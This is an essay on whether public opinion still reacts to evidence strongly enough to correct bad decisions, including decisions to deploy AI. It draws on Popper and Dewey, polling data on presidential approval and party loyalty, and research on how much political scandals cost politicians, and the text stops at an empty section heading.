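# Whether public opinion still responds to evidence well enough to oversee advanced AI

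## How public opinion can correct a bad decision

Public opinion is one way democracies correct their mistakes. When a government or company does something harmful, people find out and think worse of it, and their pressure leads those in charge to stop or repair the harm. Political scientists have studied parts of this process for decades, mostly in the United States. The process matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies and governments are putting powerful systems to use before anyone knows all their effects, so some bad decisions will come to light only afterwards. Those decisions will stand for longer if people no longer change their minds when things go wrong, or if their change of mind has no effect.

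### Democracy as a way of undoing mistakes

The philosopher Karl Popper thought the best argument for democracy was that it lets people undo mistakes. Political thinkers since Plato had asked who should rule. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) asked a more practical question instead: how can people set up a state so that they can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed? A year earlier, in Der Spiegel (1987), he had divided all states into two kinds solely by whether their people can do this. His argument does not depend on wise voters, and he granted that majorities often misjudge. He claimed only that dismissal by majority vote is the least bad way yet invented to limit the damage. The argument grew out of his philosophy of science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he wanted the citizens and institutions of an open society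 to share the critical spirit of natural science.

Popper argued that election day should be a "Day of Judgment", on which a government answers for what it did and failed to do, and that this is possible only if voters can tell who was responsible. He opposed proportional representation largely because partners in a coalition can each blame the others. One can accept his condition without accepting his case for two-party systems. He also conceded that civil servants are hard, perhaps impossible, to hold to account.

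The American philosopher John Dewey had a broader notion of correction. He treated a policy as an experiment, which the public tries, watches and revises. In *The epistemology of democracy*, Elizabeth Anderson (2006) defends his model against two rival theorems about how a group arrives at a good answer. Under the first, the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not. (Three voters who are each right 60% of the time yield a correct majority about 65% of the time.) Under the second, a varied group of problem-solvers beats a group of the ablest individuals, given certain conditions. Anderson prefers Dewey's model because it accounts for people's different knowledge, the discussion that surrounds a vote, and feedback through regular elections and protests, all of which the theorems handle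 poorly.

Popper's remedy for a bad decision is to remove the people in charge. Anderson says protest and argument can also change a policy while the same people stay in their posts. This is the only kind of correction available when the decision-maker is unelected.

### From an event to a changed decision

Suppose, as an invented case, that a state agency adopts an AI system to screen welfare claims. For the public to correct the mistake, six things have to happen:

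1. An event occurs. The system wrongly cuts off 3,000 households.
2. People learn of it, from the news or from a neighbor who has lost her payments.
3. They revise their beliefs. Those who thought the system accurate now think it makes many errors.
4. They revise their verdicts. They think worse of the screening program, the agency or the governor.
5. They act: they complain, protest, sue or vote differently.
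6. Decision-makers respond. The agency withdraws the system and repays the households.

A belief is about a fact, while a verdict is a person's overall judgment of a politician, party, company or policy. Someone can accept that the system made 3,000 errors and still support it because the clerks it replaced made 5,000, or because she blames the contractor. So keeping the same verdict after seeing new evidence doesn't prove that a person is unwilling to consider it.

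Psychologists have long described persuasion as this kind of sequence. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* describes William McGuire's version, which has twelve steps, from exposure to a message to settled habit. A person must complete each step before reaching the next.

Many of the steps between receiving information and acting on it can fail at once, as a trial in rural Kenya illustrates. Lieberman, Posner and Tsai (2014), in *Does Information Lead to More Active Citizenship?*, studied 550 households in 26 villages. In some villages, volunteers had tested children's reading and arithmetic, told parents the results and left suggestions for improvement. About three months later, the informed parents were no more active than the others, at school or at home. Of the parents who remembered the scores, 60% said they were about what they had expected, so they had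 little reason to change their views. The test was set at the level of six- and seven-year-olds, and over half of the children passed every part, so the results were falsely reassuring. Only 6% of respondents thought that parents bore the main responsibility for seeing that teachers turned up and taught, and 72% would not have known what to do about a problem at the school.

None of these failures alone explained the result. Parents of younger children, who had probably received bad news, did no more than their counterparts in households without the test, and the same was true of parents who knew what steps to take. Lieberman and colleagues had too small a sample to test all the conditions together, but the pattern is what one would expect if fixing one failure leaves the others in place.

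### Responsiveness, and how losses multiply

Responsiveness (some writers prefer "elasticity") is how far public support moves for an event or fact of a given size:

responsiveness = change in support ÷ size of the event

If the screening program wrongly cuts off 3,000 households and support for it then falls by 21 percentage points, responsiveness is 7 points per thousand households wrongly cut off.

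Polls measure the top of this fraction, the change in support. The bottom, the size of the event, is harder to measure because there is no agreed scale for comparing a bribery case with a recession, so a smaller change in support may mean a more stubborn public or only a smaller event. An average can also hide changes in opinion, since a tenth of the public warming to a policy cancels out a tenth cooling on it. A higher number is not always better, because a public that reacts strongly to every false alarm will force the reversal of good decisions along with bad ones.

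Responsiveness in this sense covers only the steps up to the verdict. To illustrate the later steps, suppose there are 1,000 supporters of the screening program and a made-up share for each step. The right-hand columns show the result when every share is cut by a tenth.

| Step | Share who take it | People remaining | Share after the fall | People remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hear of the error | 60% | 600 | 54% | 540 |
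| Revise their belief | 70% | 420 | 63% | 340 |
| Withdraw their support | 50% | 210 | 45% | 153 |
| Act | 20% | 42 | 18% | 28 |

None of the individual changes, such as a fall from 60% to 54% in the share of people who had heard of the error, would alarm anyone. Together, they have reduced responsiveness from 7 points per thousand households to about 5, and the number of people who act by a third. If any one share were zero, the final number would be zero too, however much news coverage the error received.

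This arithmetic assumes that changing one share leaves the others the same, but in practice the steps interact. People who follow the news closely are also more likely to act on it, so publicity that reaches the uninterested may add many people who hear the news but few who protest. A party leader who calls the report a smear can stop supporters from both believing it and acting on it. Officials sometimes give way before anyone has complained because they expect trouble, and formal models of accountability include this anticipation. The response of decision-makers cannot be treated as a share of the public, because an agency may ignore 28 or 42 complaints but yield at 400. The table is useful mainly as a reminder to look at every step, and surveys can measure most of the steps separately.

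### Who makes decisions about AI

An AI deployment decision is a choice by a company or public body to release, use, limit or withdraw an AI system, or to build what it runs on. Companies decide when to release the most capable systems, known as frontier models, and in the United States much of the federal oversight of those releases depends on their consent. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to let the government review its models before release under a voluntary executive order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Three months later the White House still had not published its rules for such reviews, and Stan pointed out that only the big companies had read them (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). In October the White House and several leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier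 Responsibilities. Londono welcomes much of it and describes it as a voluntary path toward self-regulation (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). The companies are also helping to shape whatever binding rules may follow. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found many proposals but no clear rules (2026, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*).

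Public bodies also make such decisions. Agencies buy AI systems and use them on citizens. Legislatures set terms for developers, as California's did in 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Much then depends on the officials who carry out the law. Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices in implementing the act will have effects across the country and abroad.

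Few of these people face voters' judgment on AI. The public doesn't elect chief executives or agency procurement officers, so it can't directly use Popper's remedy of dismissing them. Voters do elect legislators, but they judge them on many issues at once, and a voter who dislikes a legislator's record on AI may still support them for their record on taxes. Public pressure usually has to pass through a legislator, a statute and a regulator before it reaches a company, and it can weaken at each step.

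Local government is the exception. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, the large computing sites that run AI. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that they backed restrictions or bans in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four of its communities, including Conneaut, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five others banned all data centers. Voters worried about water, electricity, noise and land. They were judging the buildings and their effects on neighbors, and a company can still release any model it likes from a site elsewhere.

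Austin (2026) complains in the opinion piece *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials are making the important choices without political accountability. The piece cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation and 63% favored a pause in AI development and data center construction until safeguards are in place. Those figures suggest a gap between what the public wants and what decision-makers do, but they do not show whether evidence led anyone to hold these views.

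### Three answers in dispute

Researchers and commentators disagree about how well public opinion now corrects bad decisions. Some argue that people have become less responsive to evidence. They say that people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, and that party loyalty now protects leaders from news that would once have reduced their support. To establish that this is a change, defenders of this view have to show that events of similar size now move support less than they used to, not just that voters today are stubborn.

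Others hold that people still revise their beliefs but don't change their political judgments to match. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, ran two experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In one, participants read a news article about Donald Trump's suggestion that crime was rising. Some versions added official statistics showing a long decline, and some of these also included a dismissal of the statistics by Trump's campaign chairman. The other experiment corrected a claim about jobs that Trump made in a televised debate. The corrections made beliefs more accurate even among Trump's supporters, and the chairman's dismissal did not prevent this. Attitudes toward Trump did not measurably change. However, a single misstatement is minor, and a voter could reasonably accept the correction and still support her candidate.

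The most pessimistic view is that the public never did much to correct bad decisions. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue, in a book reviewed by the History News Network, that voters who reward or punish a government for the economy mostly judge it by the last six months before the election, a period over which the government has little control. This does less harm when those months resemble the rest of the government's term, but when they don't, voters may punish a government for bad luck and overlook its bad policies.

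Field trials outside the United States have found similar results. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) pooled six trials from Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, with 24,007 observations. In the two months before an election, the researchers privately gave voters accurate information about how their politicians had performed. Among voters for whom this was bad news, support for the incumbent rose by 0.36 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The trials could reliably have detected a shift of about five percentage points. On average, the information did not change what people thought of the politicians' honesty and effort either. A flyer or a text message is much weaker than a scandal that fills the news for weeks, and Dunning and colleagues allow that a much larger campaign might work.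 But if voters' response was always this weak, then courts, inspectors and rival politicians made many of the corrections that democratic theory credits to voters, and a fall in responsiveness would do less harm than it first appears.

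## Whether presidential approval and party loyalty still move with events

Showing that responsiveness has fallen requires a measure that goes back decades. The United States has two good ones, because the polling company Gallup has regularly asked Americans since the 1950s whether they approve of the president's performance and which party they identify with. Approval measures people's opinion of one politician. Party identification is a deeper attachment, which political scientists long thought was lasting and hardly affected by daily news.

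### Party loyalty and the economy since 1953

The political scientists Michael MacKuen, Robert Erikson and James Stimson challenged that view in 1989. They studied macropartisanship, the Democrats' share of everyone who identifies with one of the two main parties. Between 1953 and 1987 it moved toward the president's party when people felt good about the economy and away when they felt bad, suggesting that performance in office affected even party loyalty.

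To see whether this still holds, Green, Hamel and Miller, in *Macropartisanship Revisited*, extended the data to early 2021. They used this equation for each quarter:

M(t) = a + b × M(t−1) + c × S(t) × P(t) + d × P(t) + error

M is macropartisanship on a scale from 0 to 1, and M(t−1) is its value one quarter earlier. S is consumer sentiment, a survey index of how people feel about their own finances and the economy, divided by 100. P is 1 under a Democratic president and −1 under a Republican, so that good times help the president's party. The number c is the immediate effect of sentiment, and b is the share of any change that carries over into the next quarter. In a second version, Green and colleagues replaced sentiment with presidential approval.

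| | 1953–87 | 1988–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect of consumer sentiment (standard error) | 0.0383 (0.0131) | 0.0121 (0.0115) |
| Carry-over, sentiment version | 0.8566 | 0.7256 |
| Immediate effect of approval (standard error) | 0.0452 (0.0128) | 0.0779 (0.0123) |
| Carry-over, approval version | 0.8239 | 0.4983 |
| Median movement per quarter | 1.07 points | 1.08 points |

By these coefficients, a typical fall in sentiment, 11.6 points on the index, moved macropartisanship against the president's party by about 0.44 percentage points in the same quarter in the earlier period and by 0.14 in the later one. The gap widens if sentiment stays low, because part of each quarter's loss carries over. If it stayed that low indefinitely, the total loss would approach c ÷ (1 − b) × 0.116, or about 3.1 points in the earlier period and 0.5 in the later one. Green and colleagues give the example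 of Jimmy Carter's presidency, when sentiment collapsed. Their model for all years combined implies that the Democrats lost 3.6 points as a result. Under the model for recent decades, they would have lost 0.9.

The apparent steep fall in responsiveness rests on imprecise estimates. The later coefficient is compatible with no effect and with an effect nearly as large as the earlier one. The two coefficients differ by 0.0262, about one and a half standard errors, and a gap at least that wide would turn up about 13% of the time if the true effect had not changed (p = 0.134). The effect has not necessarily vanished just because one estimate is statistically significant and the other is not. Green and colleagues did find that the equation as a whole changed between the periods (p = 0.003), partly because the carry-over shrank. They call their evidence "suggestive but equivocal", which seems right.

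Changes in presidential approval now have a larger immediate effect on macropartisanship, but the effect fades much sooner. A ten-point fall in a president's approval used to move macropartisanship by 0.45 points at once and now moves it by 0.78. After a year, 46% of a shift remained in the earlier period and only 6% in the later one. George W. Bush's long slide in approval during his second term would have raised the Democrats' share by 5.2 points under the old pattern and by 3.8 under the new one. Even the larger immediate effect calls for caution because both measures come from the same Gallup polls. A sample that happens to contain too many Democrats will overstate both the Democrats' share and a Democratic president's popularity.

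Party loyalties still move about as much from quarter to quarter as they ever did, although some of that movement is sampling error. Less of the movement seems to follow the economy than before, and shifts reverse sooner. If a change occurred, it came well before Donald Trump entered politics. Statistical searches for dates when the relationship between party loyalty and the economy shifted found them in the mid-1960s, mid-1980s, mid-1990s and mid-2000s, but none during Trump's rise or first term.

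Changes in polling may explain part of the pattern. Far fewer people now answer surveys, and Green and colleagues suggest that the remaining respondents may be unusually committed partisans. The consumer sentiment index may also have become a worse measure of the economy. If Republicans now report gloom whenever a Democrat is president, the index partly measures party loyalty, and its correlation with anything else will weaken even among voters who respond to real conditions as much as before.

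### What unemployment costs the party in power

People can keep their party identification and still vote against their party or stay home. Economic voting is the tendency to reward the governing party for a good economy and punish it for a bad one. In *Is It Still the Economy?*, Moreira (2025) tested whether polarization weakens this tendency, using results from 3,108 counties in the eight presidential elections from 1992 to 2020. Moreira measured polarization as the distance between the median Democrat and the median Republican in the House of Representatives, on a scale based on members' votes. That distance grew from 0.66 in 1991 to 0.89 in 2019.

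Moreira illustrates the result with a hypothetical Pennsylvania county where unemployment rises by 2.3 points from about 6%. When the distance between the parties is 0.6, the president's party loses about 2 percentage points of the electorate, compared with about 1 point when the distance is 0.85. The opposition's gain shrinks from 1 point to almost nothing, while the rise in abstention (which includes votes for small parties) shrinks from over 1.5 points to about 1. At 0.85, most of the loss therefore comes from people who abstain or vote for a small party instead of switching to the opposition.

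Moreira also looked at surveys of individual voters and found that two of the steps between an event and a vote were weaker among partisans who saw the parties as far apart. These partisans were less likely to rate the economy badly under a president of their own party, and those who did were less likely to punish the party for it.

The claim that polarization halves the effect of unemployment deserves some caution. The "moderate" case in the comparison, a distance of 0.6, was normal before 1990 but lies outside the range of Moreira's data, so it is an extrapolation. Polarization also rose almost steadily over the period, as did many other things that might make voters less responsive, such as partisan media. The result held when Moreira allowed for a general trend over time, but eight elections are too few to separate such causes well. One of the eight was in 2020, when a pandemic had pushed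 up unemployment and many voters may reasonably not have blamed the president for it. Some earlier studies of local economies found no change in economic voting over time. Moreira attributes the disagreement to how those studies defined the vote and to the fact that they removed nationwide trends, which would also remove any effect of polarization.

Robert Embree reached the same conclusion as Moreira in a separate study of state results. According to ICPSR's *Political polarization weakens the link between the economy and voting* (2024), his explanation is that a polarized electorate has fewer swing voters.

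### How the opposing party stopped moving

*Motivated Reasoning, Public Opinion, and Presidential Approval* (Donovan, Kellstedt and colleagues, 2019) examines approval of every president from Ronald Reagan to Barack Obama, separating the president's own party from the opposing party. In both groups, approval became less and less closely tied to people's assessments of the economy, and the change came first among the president's opponents.

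Most of the response to events used to come from the president's opponents. *The Aggregated Consequences of Motivated Reasoning* (Lebo and Cassino, 2007) found that between 1955 and 2005, partisans rewarded and punished presidents for the economy, but only presidents of the other party. Democrats would credit a Republican president with a boom and blame him for a slump, while most Republicans kept approving of him in both.

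*Trump's job approval rating is low by historical standards* (Gracia and Kiley, 2026), compiled for the Pew Research Center, shows that approval among a president's opponents now has little room to move. The table gives the highest and lowest yearly average approval in each party for four presidents whose popularity fell heavily and for Trump's two terms.

| President | Own party, highest to lowest | Opposing party, highest to lowest |
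|---|---|---|
| Nixon | 85% to 53% | 49% to 13% |
| Carter | 72% to 46% | 46% to 24% |
| George W. Bush | 92% to 63% | 46% to 8% |
| Trump, first term | 89% to 83% | 8% to 4% |
| Biden | 87% to 72% | 10% to 4% |
| Trump, second term to July 2026 | 87% to 81% | 6% to 5% |

Some of the apparent fall in responsiveness comes from where approval ratings start. A president who starts with almost no support from the other party will have a flatter approval line even if everyone judges events as carefully as before, because people who already disapprove cannot lower the rating further when events disappoint them. If Democrats make up a third of adults, Bush could lose about 15 points of national approval among them, while Trump could lose only 2.

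A wide partisan gap at the start of a presidency is still a problem. Nearly half of Democrats approved of Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, over his presidency, and the gap between the parties averaged 39 points. Under Trump it has been 80 points in his first term and 78 in his second, the widest in more than seventy years of polling. Voters who reject a president in his first month are judging his party or his past, so his conduct in office can only confirm what they think. Any change in the national figure then has to come from independents and his own supporters, who were the least inclined to punish him, according to Lebo and Cassino.

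### Whether partisans see a different economy

Judgments of presidents might depend less on the economy now because Democrats and Republicans no longer agree on how it is doing. Ang, Reeves and colleagues tested this in *Partisanship, Economic Assessments, and Presidential Accountability* with a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly. In eight waves between September 2016 and January 2018, people rated the economy as poor, only fair, good or excellent. The presidency passed from Obama to Trump during that period, so Democrats lost the White House and Republicans gained it.

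Partisan bias was modest. Moving from strong opposition to the president's party to strong support for it raised a person's rating of the national economy by 0.34 on the four-point scale, after allowing for unemployment and the stock market. For the person's own household finances, the figure was 0.13. Republicans' ratings of the economy rose gradually, without a sudden jump when Trump won or when he took office, and passed those of Democrats only in July 2017.

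By contrast, the same change in a person's relation to the president's party came with a 2.22-point change in presidential approval, on a scale of the same length. Of the 879 people who rated the sitting president in both October 2016 and April 2017, 80% changed their rating by at least two categories.

Ang and colleagues conclude that partisanship does not seriously undermine presidential accountability. Accountability requires that evidence about the economy reach people and that their view of the economy affect their approval of the president. The study supports the first condition better than the second. People kept a fairly steady view of the economy, so evidence about it was still reaching them. The large swing in approval cannot show whether that view affected their ratings, since people were rating two different men and had many honest reasons to prefer one of them. The period also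 contained no recession, and partisans may find it harder to admit that their own president has presided over a slump than to agree that the economy is improving slowly.

### What a flat line can hide

An unresponsive public is only one of several quite different conditions that could keep a president's approval stable. In Pew's polls, Trump's approval stayed between 36% and 44% from March 2017 to November 2018, and his first term seemed to many observers to prove that events no longer mattered.

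Approval can stay flat even when voters respond to events. The events may have been small, or they may have offset one another. If a strong jobs report raises approval by 6 points and a failed bill lowers it by 6, approval will end where it started, as it would if voters had ignored both. Voters may also have expected the news. If a candidate promises tariffs, people who dislike tariffs will disapprove from the first day in office. The polls will not move when the tariffs arrive, because those people responded during the campaign, before the approval series began. Brief responses can also be hard to see in a quarterly average, where a shock that lowers approval for three weeks may barely show.

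To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure the size of each event separately from the public's reaction to it. MacKuen, Erikson and Stimson tried to do this by including a data series on scandals and international crises in their original analysis. Green and colleagues had to leave that series out because nobody has produced a comparable quarterly one for the years after 1987. The best long-run comparison therefore covers the economy, which can be measured independently of public opinion, but omits wars, blunders and abuses of office. It would also miss the public's response to a harmful decision about deploying AI, because nobody has measured events of that kind.

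Building the missing series would be difficult. If a researcher uses the polls to decide which events were large, large events will always appear to move the polls. Counting news stories has a milder form of the same problem, because editors give more space to stories that already hold their audience's attention. Raters who have not seen the polls could score each event instead, but raters in 2026 know how the events of 1974 turned out and may judge them by today's standards. Even economic measures are hard to compare across events, because a one-point rise in unemployment after a government's own policy fails differs in meaning from the same rise after a pandemic.

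### Trump's fall in 2025–26

Trump's second term offers a better test than his first because his approval rating moved this time. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Trump's approval rating keeps falling after midterm losses* that Trump's approval in the Economist/YouGov series fell from 50% in mid-February 2025 to 32% on November 9–11, 2026. Pew recorded a similar fall, from 47% in February 2025 to 30% in early October 2026. Polling averages put his approval higher in November 2026, at 36% to 39%.

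Part of the final drop comes from a change in who was polled. *How Trump's approval rating has changed since midterms drubbing* (Stevenson, 2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll taken on November 4–6 that put Trump's approval at 36%. That poll covered only registered voters, while the 32% came from a sample of all citizens, so the two figures do not show that he lost four points in a week.

Voters had substantial issues to react to. In October, Peoples and Sanders (2026) reported in *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* that about eight in ten registered voters named the economy or the cost of living among their top issues. About two-thirds named healthcare, and a similar share named the war with Iran. After the election, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 19% of Americans approved of Trump's handling of rising prices and 26% approved of his handling of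 the war.

Trump's second-term approval fell 17 or 18 points in under two years, which rules out the claim that public opinion no longer responds to events at all. Joe Biden's approval also fell, from 59% to 37% in Pew's polls between April 2021 and July 2022, when the parties were already far apart. The gap between Republicans and Democrats was almost the same in both of Trump's terms, so polarization alone cannot explain why his approval was flat in the first and fell in the second. The events probably differed more than the public did, although Trump may also have returned to office with more supporters who were only loosely attached to him.

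It is harder to say whether approval moved as much as it once would have, because there is no scale for measuring the size of the events. A war and a surge in prices are large shocks, and a more responsive public might have turned against the president faster or further. Approval would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, since Biden, Obama, Bill Clinton and Reagan all lost support in their first years.

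### Which Republicans changed their minds

The decline came mainly from Trump's own side, where Lebo and Cassino's account gives the least reason to expect it. Gracia and Kiley report that between February 2025 and July 2026, approval fell from 84% to 69% among Republicans and independents who lean Republican, and from 10% to 6% among Democrats and those who lean Democratic.

Those two declines are too small to explain the overall fall of 13 points over the same period. If everyone belonged to one of the two groups, the national figures would imply that the Republican side shrank from about half of adults to about 44%. This estimate is rough because some people lean to neither party, but it suggests that some people who came to disapprove of Trump stopped calling themselves Republicans, a shift that macropartisanship measures and approval within each party does not.

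Roughly 60% of Republicans identified with MAGA, Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement, and their approval of him hardly changed. YouGov (2026) found that 92% of them approved of Trump in August 2026, down from 94% in January. Among the 30% or so of Republicans who said they were not MAGA supporters, approval fell from 90% at the start of the term to 60% in January 2026 and 51% in August. YouGov's *Who are the non-MAGA Republicans?* gives a lower starting figure of 83%, averaged over the first three polls of the term, but the fall is still more than 30 points. Approval among independents fell from 32% to 18% between January and August 2026.

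Republicans choose whether to call themselves MAGA and can stop, so this doesn't necessarily show that most of the party is immune to events while a minority responds. In a group of 100 Republicans, for example, 60 might call themselves MAGA, with 54 of those 60 approving of Trump and 24 of the other 40 approving. If the six MAGA supporters who don't approve drop the label, approval rises from 90% to 100% among MAGA Republicans and falls from 60% to 52% among the rest, even though nobody has changed their mind about Trump.

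The membership of the two groups has changed. Brookings (2026) notes that in Economist/YouGov polls the share of Republicans who call themselves MAGA rose from 38% in September 2022 to 62% in May 2026. But Newsweek's *Three Polls That Show Donald Trump is Losing His Base* (2025) reports that the MAGA share fell seven points between April and December 2025 in polling for NBC News, which asks people where they primarily align. Only a panel survey that fixed each person's label at the start could show how many committed supporters changed their minds.

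Weekly figures for such groups are also unreliable. In January 2026, YouGov (2026) recorded Trump's net approval among Republicans (percent approving minus percent disapproving) at +77, then +62, then +72 in successive weeks. Noise on that scale could create or conceal a small change among MAGA supporters. But many Republicans did turn against a president of their own party. Noise could not produce a drop of more than 30 points that lasted for months, and relabeling cannot explain why approval fell among Republicans as a whole.

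### The midterm result as a verdict

The elections of November 3, 2026, left Democrats, the party opposing President Trump, with at least 258 of the 435 seats in the House, a gain of 44, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). It was their largest House majority since 1992. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which draws on a survey of about 80,000 voters, suggests that young people were less likely to back House Republicans than they had been to support Trump in 2024.

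In May, a little over half of the non-MAGA Republicans who disapproved of Trump still planned to vote for a Republican, and about one in six planned to vote for a Democrat (YouGov, 2026). Many of the rest were unsure or planned not to vote, much as Moreira's results would predict. Among the 24% of non-MAGA Republicans who somewhat disapproved of Trump, 71% planned to vote for a Republican and only 4% for a Democrat. Among the 18% who strongly disapproved, 31% planned to vote for a Republican and 32% for a Democrat. YouGov's *Trump's net approval hits a new low* (2026) found in November that a quarter of the people who voted for Trump in 2024 did not approve of his performance.

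Seats are also a poor measure of how far opinion has moved. Democrats gained 40 House seats in 2018, when Pew put Trump's approval at 41%, and only four more in 2026, when he was about ten points less popular. They began with more seats this time, so fewer easy gains remained. It is also hard to tell from such a result which decisions voters wanted undone, because they could not remove the president or vote separately on the war, prices and healthcare. They could only hand Congress to his opponents, who now have the power to investigate him and block his legislation.

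### Beyond the United States

All these findings come from a country with two dominant parties. Moreira chose it partly because polarization is simpler to measure between two parties than among six. The same forces may work differently in multiparty systems, where a disappointed voter can often move to a similar party instead of the main opposing one. That should make support easier to lose. But coalitions make it harder to tell who is responsible, as Popper complained, and political scientists have found that voters' ability to blame a government for the economy depends on such arrangements.

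In September 2022, Liz Truss's new government in Britain announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. The price of government bonds fell sharply and her party's poll ratings collapsed. Within a month the government had reversed most of the cuts and Truss had announced her resignation. Voters reacted quickly to a large, unexpected event that was clearly caused by the government. But the bond market reacted faster, and her own party's members of parliament forced her out more than two years before an election was due.

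## Whether scandals still cost politicians support

Researchers can measure how the public responds to evidence by comparing a politician's support before and after a scandal breaks. If the public has become less responsive, a scandal today should reduce support less than a similar one did in the 1970s. Several American studies suggest that it does, but it is hard to say which scandals are similar, and most of the longest records show who stayed in office rather than what voters thought.

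### Fifty years of American scandals

*Do Scandals Matter?* (Rottinghaus, 2023) examined scandals involving presidents, governors and members of Congress from 1972 to 2021. It defined a scandal as an allegation of illegal, unethical or immoral wrongdoing. Rottinghaus recorded how long scandals lasted and looked for what made them end badly for the official sooner (Hawley, 2023, *Research finds scandals have less impact on politicians than they used to*). Politicians generally survived scandals more often in the polarized era, which he dates from the mid-1990s.

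The effect of scandals varies by office and period. They led to more resignations from Congress in the Watergate era, while fewer White House officials resigned over them in the 1990s. Officials in Donald Trump's first White House did not survive scandals at higher rates than their predecessors, although Trump once boasted that he could shoot somebody on Fifth Avenue without losing voters. Many of his cabinet members lost their posts, but Rottinghaus told Hawley that they held on a little longer than they would have before.

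A later book by Rottinghaus, *Scandal* (2025), makes the stronger claim that scandals have swayed fewer and fewer voters over time. Its figures on resignations give that claim little support. According to a review in Washington Monthly, 47% of scandals ended in resignation in the Watergate era, about 50% in the 1980s, 40% under Bill Clinton, 43% under George W. Bush and 45% in Trump's first term.

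Differences this small may be due to chance. Rottinghaus found 156 presidential scandals. If the rates refer to those, as the division by administration suggests, each of the five periods contains about 31 scandals at most, and a rate of 45% among 31 cases has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Resignations could have risen or fallen substantially without the change showing in these figures.

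The number of scandals among governors has dropped sharply since 2011, which Rottinghaus attributes to weaker oversight. One party controls both the governorship and the legislature in 38 states, and legislators have little reason to investigate a governor of their own party. As a result, fewer scandals come to light for voters to respond to.

Rottinghaus also excludes incompetence, unpopular actions and policy failures. If a state agency lawfully adopted a faulty AI system and cut off thousands of families, the case would enter his data only if somebody had also lied, taken a bribe or broken a rule. His data would probably leave out many harmful decisions about deploying AI.

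### Voters, parties and the decision to resign

Whether a politician survives a scandal depends on voters, the party and the politician's own choice to stay or go. A politician can therefore resign without having lost voters' support, so counting resignations can overstate how much support scandals cost. In 1856 Preston Brooks, a congressman from South Carolina, beat Senator Charles Sumner with a cane on the Senate floor over a speech against slavery. The House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to expel him. According to Washington Monthly, Brooks resigned anyway to prove that his constituents supported him, and they promptly re-elected him.

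Cabinet resignations are an especially poor guide to public opinion because voters don't elect cabinet members. Ryan Zinke, Trump's first interior secretary, stayed for 16 months amid allegations about his use of government resources for private travel, including some weeks after the administration had stopped backing him. His resignation reflected his standing with the president rather than with voters in Montana, who later sent him back to the House of Representatives.

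Parties sometimes punish politicians for scandals when voters would not. In the Niskanen Center's *Why scandals don't add up to damage candidates* (2023), the political scientist Brian Hamel describes research in Italy in which party leaders were more willing than voters to do so. One reason is that leaders worry about damage to the rest of the party, which a voter choosing between two local candidates has less reason to consider.

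George Santos, a Republican from New York, won a House seat in 2022 with about 54% of the vote and then turned out to have invented much of his biography. He refused to resign, and the House expelled him in December 2023 with nearly half of the voting Republicans in favor, so the voters who had elected him never had the chance to vote him out. More recently, Representatives Tony Gonzales, Eric Swalwell and Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick all resigned amid scandals and ethics investigations, according to George Washington University's *If corruption is supposed to end political careers*.

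Resignations could therefore fall without any change in how the public responds to scandals. Politicians may have noticed that those who refuse to resign often keep their seats. Hamel says that most politicians who run again after a scandal win, in the United States and elsewhere, so an official who knows this has good reason not to resign.

### The penalty in House elections

Election results are closer to a public verdict. Hamel and Miller (2019), in *How Voters Punish and Donors Protect Legislators Embroiled in Scandal*, studied scandals in the House between 1980 and 2010. They compared each member involved with members who were not but who had the same party, similar seniority and ideology, and a similar result in the previous election. (Hamel and Miller also worked with Green on the study of party loyalty and the economy.)

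Members lost about 4 percentage points of the vote on average after a scandal, and about 8 points if The New York Times covered it within a month. Scandals without such coverage had no detectable effect. These figures are an incomplete measure of how voters respond to evidence, because national newspapers tend to cover the worse scandals, and the larger loss may reflect the conduct as well as the publicity.

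The penalty shrank after 1994. Hamel told the Niskanen Center that it disappeared altogether, but the article says only that voters became "less punitive". The article's wording is better supported, because splitting the study's 103 cases into two periods leaves too few to distinguish no penalty from one of a point or two. The study also ends in 2010, so Hamel's view that House members still lose no votes over scandals is a guess about later elections.

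Hamel has a plausible explanation for the timing. In The Journalist's Resource's *More news coverage, more money*, he points out that Democrats had a secure House majority before 1994. A Democrat could vote out a corrupt Democratic congressman with little risk to the party's control, and a Republican had no control to lose. Once either party could win the House, a single seat might decide who ran it. On this account, voters may think as badly of bribery as they used to, but they punish it less at the polls because they have more to lose.

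Donors, by contrast, gave members about 35% more after a scandal broke than before, and about 60% more if The New York Times covered it. The whole increase came after 1994. Most individual donors live outside the member's district and hold strong partisan views, and Hamel and Miller think these donors overlook the misconduct to protect the policies they want. After a jury convicted Trump over hush-money payments in 2024, his supporters gave tens of millions of dollars within a day.

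Members may also raise more money after a scandal because it attracts stronger challengers, and members who face a serious challenge usually work harder at raising funds. Some of the more striking figures rest on very few people. The Journalist's Resource reports that members in sex scandals covered by The New York Times raised 159% more than similar colleagues, but the shares it gives imply there were only about eleven such members.

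### Who is missing from the election results

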